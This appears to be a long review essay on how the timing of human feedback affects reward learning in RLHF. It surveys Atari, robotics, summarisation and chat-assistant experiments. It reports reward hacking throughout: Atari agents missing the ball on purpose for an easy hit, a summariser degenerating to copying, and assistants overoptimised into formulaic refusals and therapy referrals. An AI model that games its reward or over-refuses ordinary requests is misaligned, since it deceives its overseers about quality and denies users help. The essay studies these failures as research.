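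Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback in general needs to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically", although no humans took part in this test. In the main experiments, people labelled clips throughout training, with a single run per task, so there is no human version of the early-only condition. The human runs offer only hints about timing. Progress on a simulated hopping robot was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and Christiano and colleagues suggest uneven labelling rates as one of several explanations.

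### Freezing a finished reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games using the RL algorithm deep Q-learning. In most setups, the agent also learned from an expert's recorded play. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 on the initial policy's play and 6,300 during training. Other schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels.

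Training ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, and the reward model stayed fixed within each round. Ibarz and colleagues call this online feedback, though strictly it is batched collection with very short rounds. They used the 5-million version of the annealing formula, which implies about 53 labels in the first round and 5 in the last. About three-quarters of the 6,300 labels arrive by the halfway point. Ziegler and colleagues later chose the same proportion for text.

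More labels improved scores in some games but not others. With expert demonstrations, scores rose with the number of comparisons in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. Pong needed very few simulated labels, while Breakout and Seaquest showed no clear trend. In Beamrider without demonstrations, the agent scored about 4,000 with 3,400 labels and 3,000 with 6,800. New comparisons can only rank behavior the agent already produces, and Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye are hard to explore. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in either game, however many comparisons it received.

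Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from a successful run with the full label schedule, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better than agents trained with continuing labels in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed, which is overoptimisation in the strict sense.

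The way the reward model learns helps explain the loopholes. A label constrains only the total reward over a 25-step clip, so the model can place the reward slightly too early and still predict the labels well. If it rewards approaching a key instead of picking it up, an agent could repeatedly approach and back away, collecting the reward on each approach without taking the key. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned rewards matched the game score less closely over short stretches of play than over long ones, and they say this makes a reward model exploitable in games where the exact timing of rewards matters.

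The frozen models almost certainly came from simulated labels too, because Ibarz and colleagues took each one from the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. Their published curves for the three failures show a single run each, so the curves are better evidence that the collapse can happen than of how often it does.

Agents that kept receiving labels also exploited the reward model in some runs. Their game score dropped while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but the drop was temporary. Once an exploit made up a noticeable share of the agent's play, it appeared in the clips and the labeller could mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues report finding persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback.

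### Two kinds of stale feedback

People often cite the two experiments together, but they made the reward model out of date in different ways.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Play that the labels covered | The start of training | A whole successful run |
| Agent trained on the fixed reward model | One that had to learn almost everything after labelling stopped | A new one, starting from scratch |
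| Labels in the comparison condition | About as many, spread through training | As many, on the agent's own play |
| Main example of failure | Endless rallies in Pong | Game score falling as predicted reward rose, in three games |

The early-only reward model was trained without examples of competent play, so its errors are unsurprising. The frozen model is a bigger problem for any plan to stop collecting labels at some point. It was trained on thousands of comparisons, including many of skilled play, and had already been used to train a successful agent. But its labels covered only the behavior that one agent happened to show during training, and another agent could find loopholes in behavior the labels did not cover.

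Both experiments are confounded because continuing labels give the agent fresh judgements but also keep changing its reward. In the Atari runs of Ibarz and colleagues, the original agent trained against each version of the reward model for 100,000 steps, whereas the new agent had 50 million steps to exploit a single version. The changing reward may therefore account for some of the protection. Training a new agent on the original sequence of 500 reward models, with no new labels, could test this. If that agent avoided the collapse, fresh judgements of its own play would be less important than they seem. Neither study included this control.

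### Later tests of timing

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) repeated the frozen-model test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They also varied how much the original agent trained between rounds of labelling. Its total training ranged up to 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each one. More training between rounds produced a better original agent but worse new agents.

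The labelled clips may explain this. With 8 million steps, most clips showed good running and few showed the transition from bad running to good, while with 1 million the clips covered the whole range more evenly. A new agent starts out running badly, and a reward model trained mostly on good running has seen few examples of that. This is another reason to keep old comparisons alongside new ones. The effect did not appear clearly in the simpler, table-based environments, and all the labels were simulated.

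In one of these simple environments, averaging five reward models instead of using one made every new agent at least as good as the original. With a single reward model, some new agents scored close to zero. The average was less likely to give extreme scores in places the labels did not cover. The original agents performed about the same either way, so the difference appeared only in the retraining test.

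The shape of the labelling schedule seems to matter less. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared constant, decreasing and increasing schedules on simulated robot tasks, using the same total number of labels for each. The initial batch was twice the constant schedule's size in the decreasing schedule and half its size in the increasing one. Over ten runs each with an error-free simulated labeller, neither gave a large gain over the constant schedule in most tasks. Gradually reducing the labelling rate is therefore probably not essential, although every schedule tested continued to collect labels as the agent learned.

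The effect of stopping labelling partway depends on the method. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents on some difficult four-legged walking and running tasks stopped improving once the feedback ended, though the paper does not report that their performance collapsed. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports a method that needed only about 100 comparisons on a running task, whatever the schedule, while a standard method did much worse even with 1,000. When a reward model needs so few labels, their timing has less effect.

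*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) is the closest recent repetition of the frozen-model test, and its results are mixed. The researchers started with hand-written rewards that agents were known to exploit. In a traffic simulator, for instance, a reward for average speed led self-driving cars to block a slip road so that no other cars could join the motorway. In each round, a simulated labeller compared the latest policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and the researchers used all the comparisons so far to fit a correction to the original reward.

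They then trained new policies on the repaired reward and found that it worked reliably across random seeds. Training for longer did no harm in the traffic simulator or in a simulation of pandemic lockdowns, but performance eventually deteriorated in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes. So a frozen reward can still work when a new agent is trained on it, even with much more optimisation, but working up to one point in training does not guarantee that it will be safe beyond that point.

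Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the 2017 approach, which learns a reward from scratch while continuing to collect labels. This approach and other baselines could oscillate or get worse as comparisons accumulated, because a small change in the reward sometimes caused a large change in behaviour. Continuing to collect labels was therefore not enough to make training stable. The results are averages over only three seeds. The repair method also started from a hand-written reward, so its advantage does not come from timing alone.

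Other recent papers have different goals. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis of a setup like that of Ibarz and colleagues, where expert demonstrations come before online preferences, and proves that enough demonstrations bring regret in the online stage towards zero. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) tries to reduce the number of labels that offline methods need. Neither goal requires repeating the early-only test, and the case for interleaving feedback still relies heavily on the 2017 test.

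### When human labellers tried to help

Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents on labels from contractors, who judged new clips about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. The contractors' labels worked about as well as simulated ones in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

The contractors caused part of the trouble by trying to coach the agent. They preferred clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, presumably to encourage it to go further. Instead, their labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that achieved nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also penalised deaths, which the game's own scoring does not, and the agent became passive. Random labelling mistakes did further damage in that game. The contractors mislabelled between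 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers simulated that error rate, it had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes earned a higher learned reward by deliberately missing the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. The labelling instructions may have contributed to this by telling people to judge only what happened within the clip, not how the agent had got there. A clip of the easy hit could therefore look good even if the agent had just lost a point to get it.

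These failures happened while people were still giving feedback, so it is hard to accept the paper's broader conclusion that a human in the training loop prevents reward hacking in Atari. Missing the ball on purpose to earn an easy hit is reward hacking by any ordinary definition. The conclusion fits the runs with simulated labels, where every new comparison pushed the reward model towards the game score, but when human labellers favoured the wrong behaviour, new comparisons could keep reinforcing it.

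### From games to text

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) generalized from the Atari and robotics results, recommending that the reward model be trained alongside the agent so that users can correct exploits as they appear. They described the evidence as preliminary, and it was not independent, since Jan Leike and Shane Legg had co-written both earlier papers.

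Leike and colleagues also point out that feedback on an agent's behaviour comes only after the agent has acted. An assistant cannot unsend a damaging email the way a game can restart after a disastrous move. For outcomes that should never happen, they want people to give feedback in advance, perhaps by judging hypothetical situations or describing them in words. Labelling the agent's actual behaviour cannot provide this advance feedback, however often people do it.

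How far the results apply to language models is uncertain, because the differences point both ways. The early-only agents of Christiano and colleagues had to progress from random button presses to competent play after their last label. A language model usually starts RL already writing fluently, and the KL penalty, which these Atari experiments lacked, keeps its output close to the text that people compared. Old comparisons should therefore go out of date more slowly for text, and the games may exaggerate the need for new ones.

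On the other hand, a game limits the inputs an agent can give the reward model. Leike and colleagues note that an agent can produce inputs that fool the reward model only through its actions in the environment. A language model writes the reward model's input directly and can produce any string of words, so it may easily reach loopholes that an Atari agent never could.

The labels also differ from those in summarization. The simulated labeller knew the true score of every clip, and the contractors could usually see whether the ball went in, but someone comparing two summaries may have to read the original post closely to notice that one is wrong.

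## Experiments with human labellers on language models

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues encountered the difficulty of judging summaries when they compared online and offline collection of human feedback on the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The model is small and weak by current standards, so the size of any effect may not carry over to newer models. They gave it four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, in either a positive, happy style or a vividly descriptive one. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

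### The online labelling schedule

In the online runs, a formula fixed how many labels had to exist before the policy could generate its $n$th output. With $N_0$ labels at the start, $N$ in total and two million outputs in a run, it was

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right).$$

Suppose 10,000 of the 60,000 labels exist when RL begins (the 10,000 is an invented figure). A quarter of the way through, the formula gives a total of 10,000 + 50,000 × 0.4375 = 31,875 labels. Three-quarters of the way through, it gives 56,875, which leaves only 3,125 to collect during the last 500,000 outputs.

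Ziegler and colleagues spaced the 19 retrainings of the reward model evenly by label count, so the retrainings were closer together early in training. If a retraining followed each twentieth of the outstanding labels, the first came after about 51,000 outputs and the last after about 1.55 million. The reward model would then have stayed fixed for more than the last fifth of the policy's training, even in the online condition.

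Some of the online labels also came from comparisons that showed two outputs from the current policy beside two from the original model. These comparisons were meant to measure progress, but the reward model was trained on them too.

### Timing made no difference to style

On the style tasks, online and offline collection worked about equally well. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model with each method on 5,000 labels, then had three labellers judge continuations of 1,024 excerpts. The online model won 50% of the time on positivity and 52% on description. Adding more labels also made little difference, as an offline model trained on 20,000 labels beat the one trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time, respectively. Nearly all the improvement came from the first 5,000 labels. The model trained on them beat a model trained on none 88% of the time on positivity and 86% on description.

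Ziegler and colleagues suggest that learning a style needs very little data, because language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of labelled examples. A reward model that recognises a cheerful sentence in the original model's writing can probably do the same in the new policy's writing. The continuations were also only 24 tokens (word fragments) long, and training held the policy at 10 nats from the reference policy for positivity and 6 for description, so the old labels were unlikely to go out of date.

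### Summaries favoured online collection, with a lot of noise

The summarisation results look different. The table shows how often labellers preferred the online model with 60,000 labels to each alternative, across 1,024 posts or articles.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Offline model, 60,000 labels | 64% | 65% |
| Online model, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Online model, 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
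| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |

The introduction to the same paper gives the online model's win rate over the offline one on Reddit posts as 71%, not 64%. Ziegler and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and it is too large to be due to the random sampling of posts. They describe how they measured the 64% figure, so it is safer to use.

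A bigger worry is that training the same model twice can give quite different results, and human labels cost too much to repeat every run. Ziegler and colleagues raise this about ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. On news, the online model scored 28.7 and the offline one 25.6, but they warn that the gap may be largely noise. Their other runs support the warning. The online model with only 15,000 labels scored 29.6, higher than either, and the one with 30,000 scored 27.0. On Reddit posts, the online and offline scores differed by about 0.1. ROUGE is also a poor guide here because it often disagrees with labellers. Stiennon and colleagues later found that it agreed with them about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained without feedback, but only about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, on summaries from a model trained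 with it.

The human judgements are noisy as well. On Reddit posts, the model with 30,000 labels beat the model with 60,000 in 60% of comparisons, and on news the model with 15,000 narrowly beat the one with 60,000. There is no obvious reason for extra labels to do harm, so chance differences between runs can probably move a win rate by ten points. The win rate of online over offline collection is 14 or 15 points above an even split. This advantage appears on both datasets, but if timing made no difference, both would still favour online collection one time in four. The result is reasonable evidence that later labels help with summaries, but weak evidence of the size of the benefit.

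### How the summariser came to copy

The results in the bottom rows of the table look suspicious. Labellers preferred a 2019 model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they liked summaries made by copying the first three sentences even more than the model's. They also preferred these copied sentences to the human-written summaries, by 97% to 3% on Reddit posts and 89% to 11% on news.

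The model had learned to do much the same thing. The online model with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It did choose which sentences to copy. It reused the first three words of 28% of all Reddit posts, but of only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". (The untrained model skipped greetings too, so this may owe nothing to the feedback.)

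The labelling instructions help explain the copying. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to mark down summaries containing information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked the untrained model's summaries themselves, only 6 of 30 were accurate on each dataset. That model sometimes copied, and the copied summaries were accurate, so labellers tended to choose them. The reward model learned to favour copying, and the policy copied more. The final model's summaries were accurate in 26 of 30 cases on Reddit and 29 of 30 on news.

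Accuracy cannot be the whole reason labellers preferred copying, because it does not explain why they preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues, who describe their model as having "degenerated to copying", suspect that some labellers used copying as a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is fair, so a labeller who looks mainly for copied text can get through more comparisons. Whether the reason was accuracy or speed, fresh comparisons would not correct the reward model, because labellers still preferred the copied summaries.

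The copying rates come from online models, so on their own they do not show that online collection made copying worse. There is indirect evidence that it did. Ziegler and colleagues found that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate, and since copied sentences are usually true, the offline model probably copied less. If so, the continuing labels made the policy more accurate but also made it copy more. The labellers' 64% and 65% preference for the online model, which is the best evidence in favour of online collection, would then partly be a preference for copied text, which is the clearest case of a degenerate strategy.

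The starting model mattered too. When Ziegler and colleagues began RL from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, again with 60,000 labels, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news. But this model often paraphrased badly, swapping names or splicing sentences together, and only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate. Labellers preferred the copying model 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news, which may have been reasonable given the other model's errors.

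### Checking labellers during a live run

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the labels and checked the freelancers who produced them. It had a few trusted labellers answer a large set of questions and kept the questions on which several agreed. It then mixed these test questions with the real ones and removed freelancers who did badly on the tests. The test questions all used outputs from the original model, so they looked just like the real questions at the start of a run. As the policy changed, its outputs stopped resembling those in the test questions, and a freelancer could in principle have told which questions were tests.

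Online collection also moved so quickly that, by the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's answers, and the policy on that reward model. Label quality was hard to maintain over a long run, and Ziegler and colleagues often discovered only after training that it had slipped. They blame this for their failure to notice and penalise the labellers' preference for copying.

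The offline runs had the same problem. Ziegler and colleagues had expected online collection to be crucial, so they gathered the offline labels under the same demand for fast answers. Labelling conditions were therefore roughly constant, which helps isolate the effect of timing. But the experiment cannot show how slow, careful offline labelling would have compared with rushed online labelling, a comparison closer to the choice a developer faces.

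They also measured agreement on their four-way choices. For Reddit summaries, the appendix gives 61% agreement between two researchers, 46% between two labellers, and 38% between a researcher and a labeller. (The main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, so either the main text or the appendix is wrong.) If the appendix is right, the labellers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as they would if many shared a shortcut. But the margins of error are too wide to be sure, and the order was reversed for the positivity task.

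A coding error in the same project reversed the reward and led a policy to write only sexually explicit text, a failure that better labels could not have prevented. Reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish, because the KL penalty would have become a bonus for moving away from natural language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty still kept the text fluent. The policy produced explicit text only because the reward model had learned from accurate feedback that labellers disliked it. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem when it had finished. They suggest giving labellers an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

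These experiences led Ziegler and colleagues to prefer batched collection. In the online system, labelling, reward-model training and RL all ran at the same time, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. The researchers often had to switch a run to offline temporarily to debug it. With batches, they could work on one part at a time. They also cite earlier work on dialogue in which online and batched training performed similarly in simulation.

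### Slower batches and closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues, an OpenAI team that included several of the same researchers, adopted batched collection the following year. They also used larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, started RL from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and changed how they managed labellers. Because they made all these changes together, the improvement over the 2019 results is not evidence for batching in particular.

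The researchers substantially changed the labelling process. New labellers did paid training on shared examples, and for some examples they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers. They kept the good labellers throughout the project and fired the worst. On a subset of summaries with many researcher labels, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

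The models no longer drifted into copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, this overlap fell from 48.9% before training on feedback to 46.0% after. For the smaller model, it rose slightly, from 49.0% to 53.3%. Better labelling may explain this, but so may the choice of starting model, which had already reduced copying in 2019.

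Stiennon and colleagues also had to choose between labelling more comparisons and getting more reliable labels. Taking a majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover as many comparisons as possible. Removing low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and removing the weaker labellers did not help.

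"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" found that additional labels improved reward models only modestly. It trained them on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, or a little over 3 points across the whole range. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points. These figures measure how well a reward model predicts labellers' choices on held-out comparisons, not how well it holds up when a policy is optimised against it.

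### How far the labels reached

Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels collected so far, and published the source of every batch. Adding up their counts shows that feedback on optimised outputs accumulated slowly. Some labelled summaries came from "best-of-N" sampling, a mild form of optimisation that needs no further training. The model writes N summaries, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

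| Reward model | Comparisons | Including an RL-trained policy's summary | Most optimised source of labelled summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 0 | Unoptimised model |
| Second | 41,914 | 0 | Best of 8, 1.2 nats |
| Third | 47,145 | 2,599 | Best of 63, 3.2 nats |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 14,680 | RL-trained policy, 19 nats |

In the overoptimisation experiment, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against the third reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the ratings dropped as the predictions rose.

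The examples of bad summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published come from a policy 250 nats from its reference policy. According to the table, no source of labelled summaries for that reward model had moved more than about 3 nats, so the reward model was scoring text far outside the range of its data. Stiennon and colleagues did not feed labels on these summaries back into training, so the experiment shows how old feedback fails but not whether new feedback would have fixed the problem.

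They avoided the problem in their main results partly by stopping much earlier. The final policies were 18 nats from their reference policy for the smaller model and 14 nats for the larger, and by then the labelled data included summaries from a policy at 19 nats. Collecting labels in batches is useful in practice because each round extends the range over which the next policy can be trained.

At 250 nats, the policy's stock phrases could replace a post's story as well as spoil the summary's style. One post was about someone who left a password saved on a work computer and whose replacement now watches Netflix all day. The summary begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer". It never mentions Netflix, and the compromise offer also appears in summaries of several unrelated posts.

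The reward model's training data may explain the pleas for help that end many of these summaries. About two-thirds of the posts came from relationship forums, where people often ask for advice. Stiennon and colleagues tested how the final reward models scored summaries with "What should I do?" added at the end, using posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than seek advice. The smaller model scored the version with the pointless question higher about 66% of the time, and the larger one only about 25% of the time. The link is only suggestive because the policy at 250 nats had trained against an earlier reward model, but RL can easily exaggerate a small bias of this kind.

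Comparing new outputs also becomes harder as the policy improves. When both summaries came from the larger model before RL, labellers agreed with one another about 71% of the time, and the reward model agreed with them 70% of the time. After RL, those figures were 60% (with a wide margin of error) and 62%. New labels cover the outputs that matter most, but each label is less reliable, so a later round may need more of them to improve the reward model by the same amount.

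Labellers' standards could also have shifted over a long project. To check for this, most batches included comparisons between the unoptimised model and human-written summaries. Preferences between these should stay the same if standards do, and they roughly did. Such a check is useful whenever labels are collected repeatedly, because a change in the labellers could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model. However, Stiennon and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same number of labels from a single early batch, so their work cannot show how much the later batches contributed.

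### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did include such a comparison in a later project, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the better reply when collecting data on helpfulness, but for harmlessness they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

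Bai and colleagues collected comparisons for helpfulness in three stages. The first 44,000 used a model that had not been through RL. The next 52,000 mostly used the best of 16 replies, as scored by a reward model trained on the first stage. The last 22,000 used RL-trained policies, which the team replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks. They call this "iterated online" training, but each week's models were trained from scratch on all the data so far, so it was batched collection with short rounds. Because RL tends to make a model's replies less varied, they let crowdworkers talk to several versions at once, taken from different weeks and points in training.

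The crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on all three stages to one trained on the first two. This result is not very informative, because the later assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 first-stage comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages, nearly the same total. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, for helpfulness only, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on all three stages.

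This is stronger evidence than the 2019 result, and it concerns a much larger model, but several things besides timing differed between the two runs:

- The labellers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think their quality probably improved.
- The prompts used in RL came partly from each run's own comparisons, so the policies practised on different questions.
- A third of the mixture was best-of-16 data. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of labels on RL-trained policies from the benefit of labels on any higher-quality replies.

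The conditions also used equal amounts of data only in the final training run. The team had already used far more than 44,000 comparisons to build the policies that produced the 15,000 from the last stage, so a team with money for only 44,000 in total could not have reproduced the mixture. Each condition was a single run, so luck may account for some of the difference, as it could in the 2019 experiment. Anthropic published the helpfulness comparisons, but *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which describes an open version of the procedure, notes that outsiders lack full access to the data, models and training details behind such results.

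### Scores that became less reliable as they rose

Bai and colleagues base their case for weekly updates on calibration, meaning how well the gap between two replies' scores predicts the share of people who prefer the higher-scoring one. Their reward model for helpfulness was very well calibrated on held-out comparisons, but it predicted which reply people preferred less accurately when both replies scored highly.

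They offer three reasons for the decline: good replies are harder to tell apart, two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores, and the training data contained few excellent replies. New feedback removes only the third. The accuracy of their final reward model is consistent with this. Even after training on all three stages, it predicted 74% of choices correctly on first-stage comparisons, 70% on the second and 67% on the third.

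Bai and colleagues tested what RL does with such a reward model by splitting their first two stages of data in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one and scored its replies with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust to this. The method probably understates the problem, because both halves of the data came from the same labellers and the same models. If both reward models overrate confident nonsense, comparing their scores won't reveal the error.

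They found the same gap in the final assistant, after the weekly updates. Weekly feedback had improved the assistant, but the reward model predicted a much bigger improvement than crowdworkers reported when they talked to successive versions. A good part of the discrepancy arose because the policy wrote only one reply during training, at the end of a dialogue that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests it had to continue from its own earlier replies. Scoring the conversations from those tests brought the predictions closer to the crowdworkers' choices but did not remove the gap, so the scores were still not trustworthy.

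The KL penalty barely constrained these policies. Bai and colleagues set its weight to 0.001, so moving 100 nats from the reference policy lowered the reward by only 0.1, and they remark that the penalty might have been unnecessary. They limited overoptimisation mostly by using large reward models and newer data, and by not training for too long.

Some errors were in the labels themselves. Bai and colleagues screened crowdworkers mainly on how well they wrote, not on whether they chose correctly, and agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers were told that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred replies with web links that did not work, a habit that weekly updates would not remove.

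### A formulaic reply that newer labels would not have fixed

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. They might tell a user who expressed the slightest displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had overoptimised harmlessness while leaving helpfulness underdeveloped. Harmlessness scores were at the very top of the range in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

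Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not obviously have fixed the problem. Refusing to answer is an easy way to avoid harm, and a refusal is hard to beat when two replies are compared only on which is less harmful. Because crowdworkers always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply, the data beyond the first turn contained almost no examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. The five weeks of updates did not address this, since all 22,000 new comparisons were about helpfulness.

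Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RL. For future work, they planned to change the crowdworkers' task to choosing the best reply to a harmful request, so that the reward model could learn what a good reply looks like.

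## Experiments with simulated labellers

The human experiments compared feedback schedules using one training run per condition, because labels cost too much to repeat the runs. Simulated labels remove that limit. A gold reward model replaces the human labellers, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, and researchers train a smaller reward model, often called the proxy, on the gold model's labels.

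The proxy is deliberately smaller than the gold model, because if it could copy the gold model perfectly, training would have no errors to exploit. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this setup as a scaled-down version of real RLHF, in which a large reward model imitates even more complex human judgement.

### What a gold model leaves out

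Experiments with a gold model leave out human inconsistency, fatigue and changes in labellers' standards over a long project. They also can't reveal mistakes that many labellers share. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, found that their labellers favoured copied sentences. A gold model with the same bias would have scored the copying as an improvement.

Gold models sometimes score answers oddly. Gao and colleagues published a series of answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Their gold model gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48 and gave 0.55 to an answer about potholes letting water in and damaging passing vehicles. Most people would surely choose the sponge, but the simulation counts a change from the sponge answer to the pothole answer as an improvement.

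The proxy may also share some of the gold model's errors, since both are similarly fine-tuned language models. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might therefore not carry over to real labellers. A policy can exploit a shared error without losing any gold score, so the simulation would understate overoptimisation.

Simulations probably also make later rounds of feedback look more useful than they would be with people. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with one another less often once RL had improved the summaries, whereas a gold model's labels are as consistent in the fourth round as in the first.

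### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022, with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimised the policy with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and separately with best-of-n sampling. They set the initial policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed

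$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept those that fitted. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

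The RL curve peaks where its derivative, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, is zero. This happens at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. With the invented values $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the peak is at $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, which is a KL divergence of $d^2 \approx 55$ nats.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 3.2 | 0.88 |
| 25 nats | 5.0 | 1.04 |
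| 55 nats | 7.4 | 1.11 |
| 100 nats | 10.0 | 1.05 |
| 200 nats | 14.1 | 0.74 |
| 403 nats | 20.1 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping anywhere between 25 and 100 nats gives a score within about 6% of the peak, but beyond 403 nats the policy is worse than it was before training.

A modest improvement in the reward model can move the peak in gold score a long way. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$ in RL, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. In the example, cutting $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 245 and raises it from 1.11 to 1.88. By contrast, a KL penalty in their runs acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

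These distances apply only to the optimisation method they were measured with, because PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score.

### Which errors another round could fix

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from ordinary noise. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and average zero, an output with proxy score $s$ has an expected quality of

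$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

With equal variances, a proxy score of 2 predicts a quality of 1. Half the apparent gain is illusory, but expected quality still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures on text unlike its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra words had stopped helping. In their formulas, $\beta$ mostly captures this second kind of error, which comparisons on new outputs can address.

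They used the RL formula to predict the effect of iterated RLHF. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, that the distances add up, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. The final gold score is then

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

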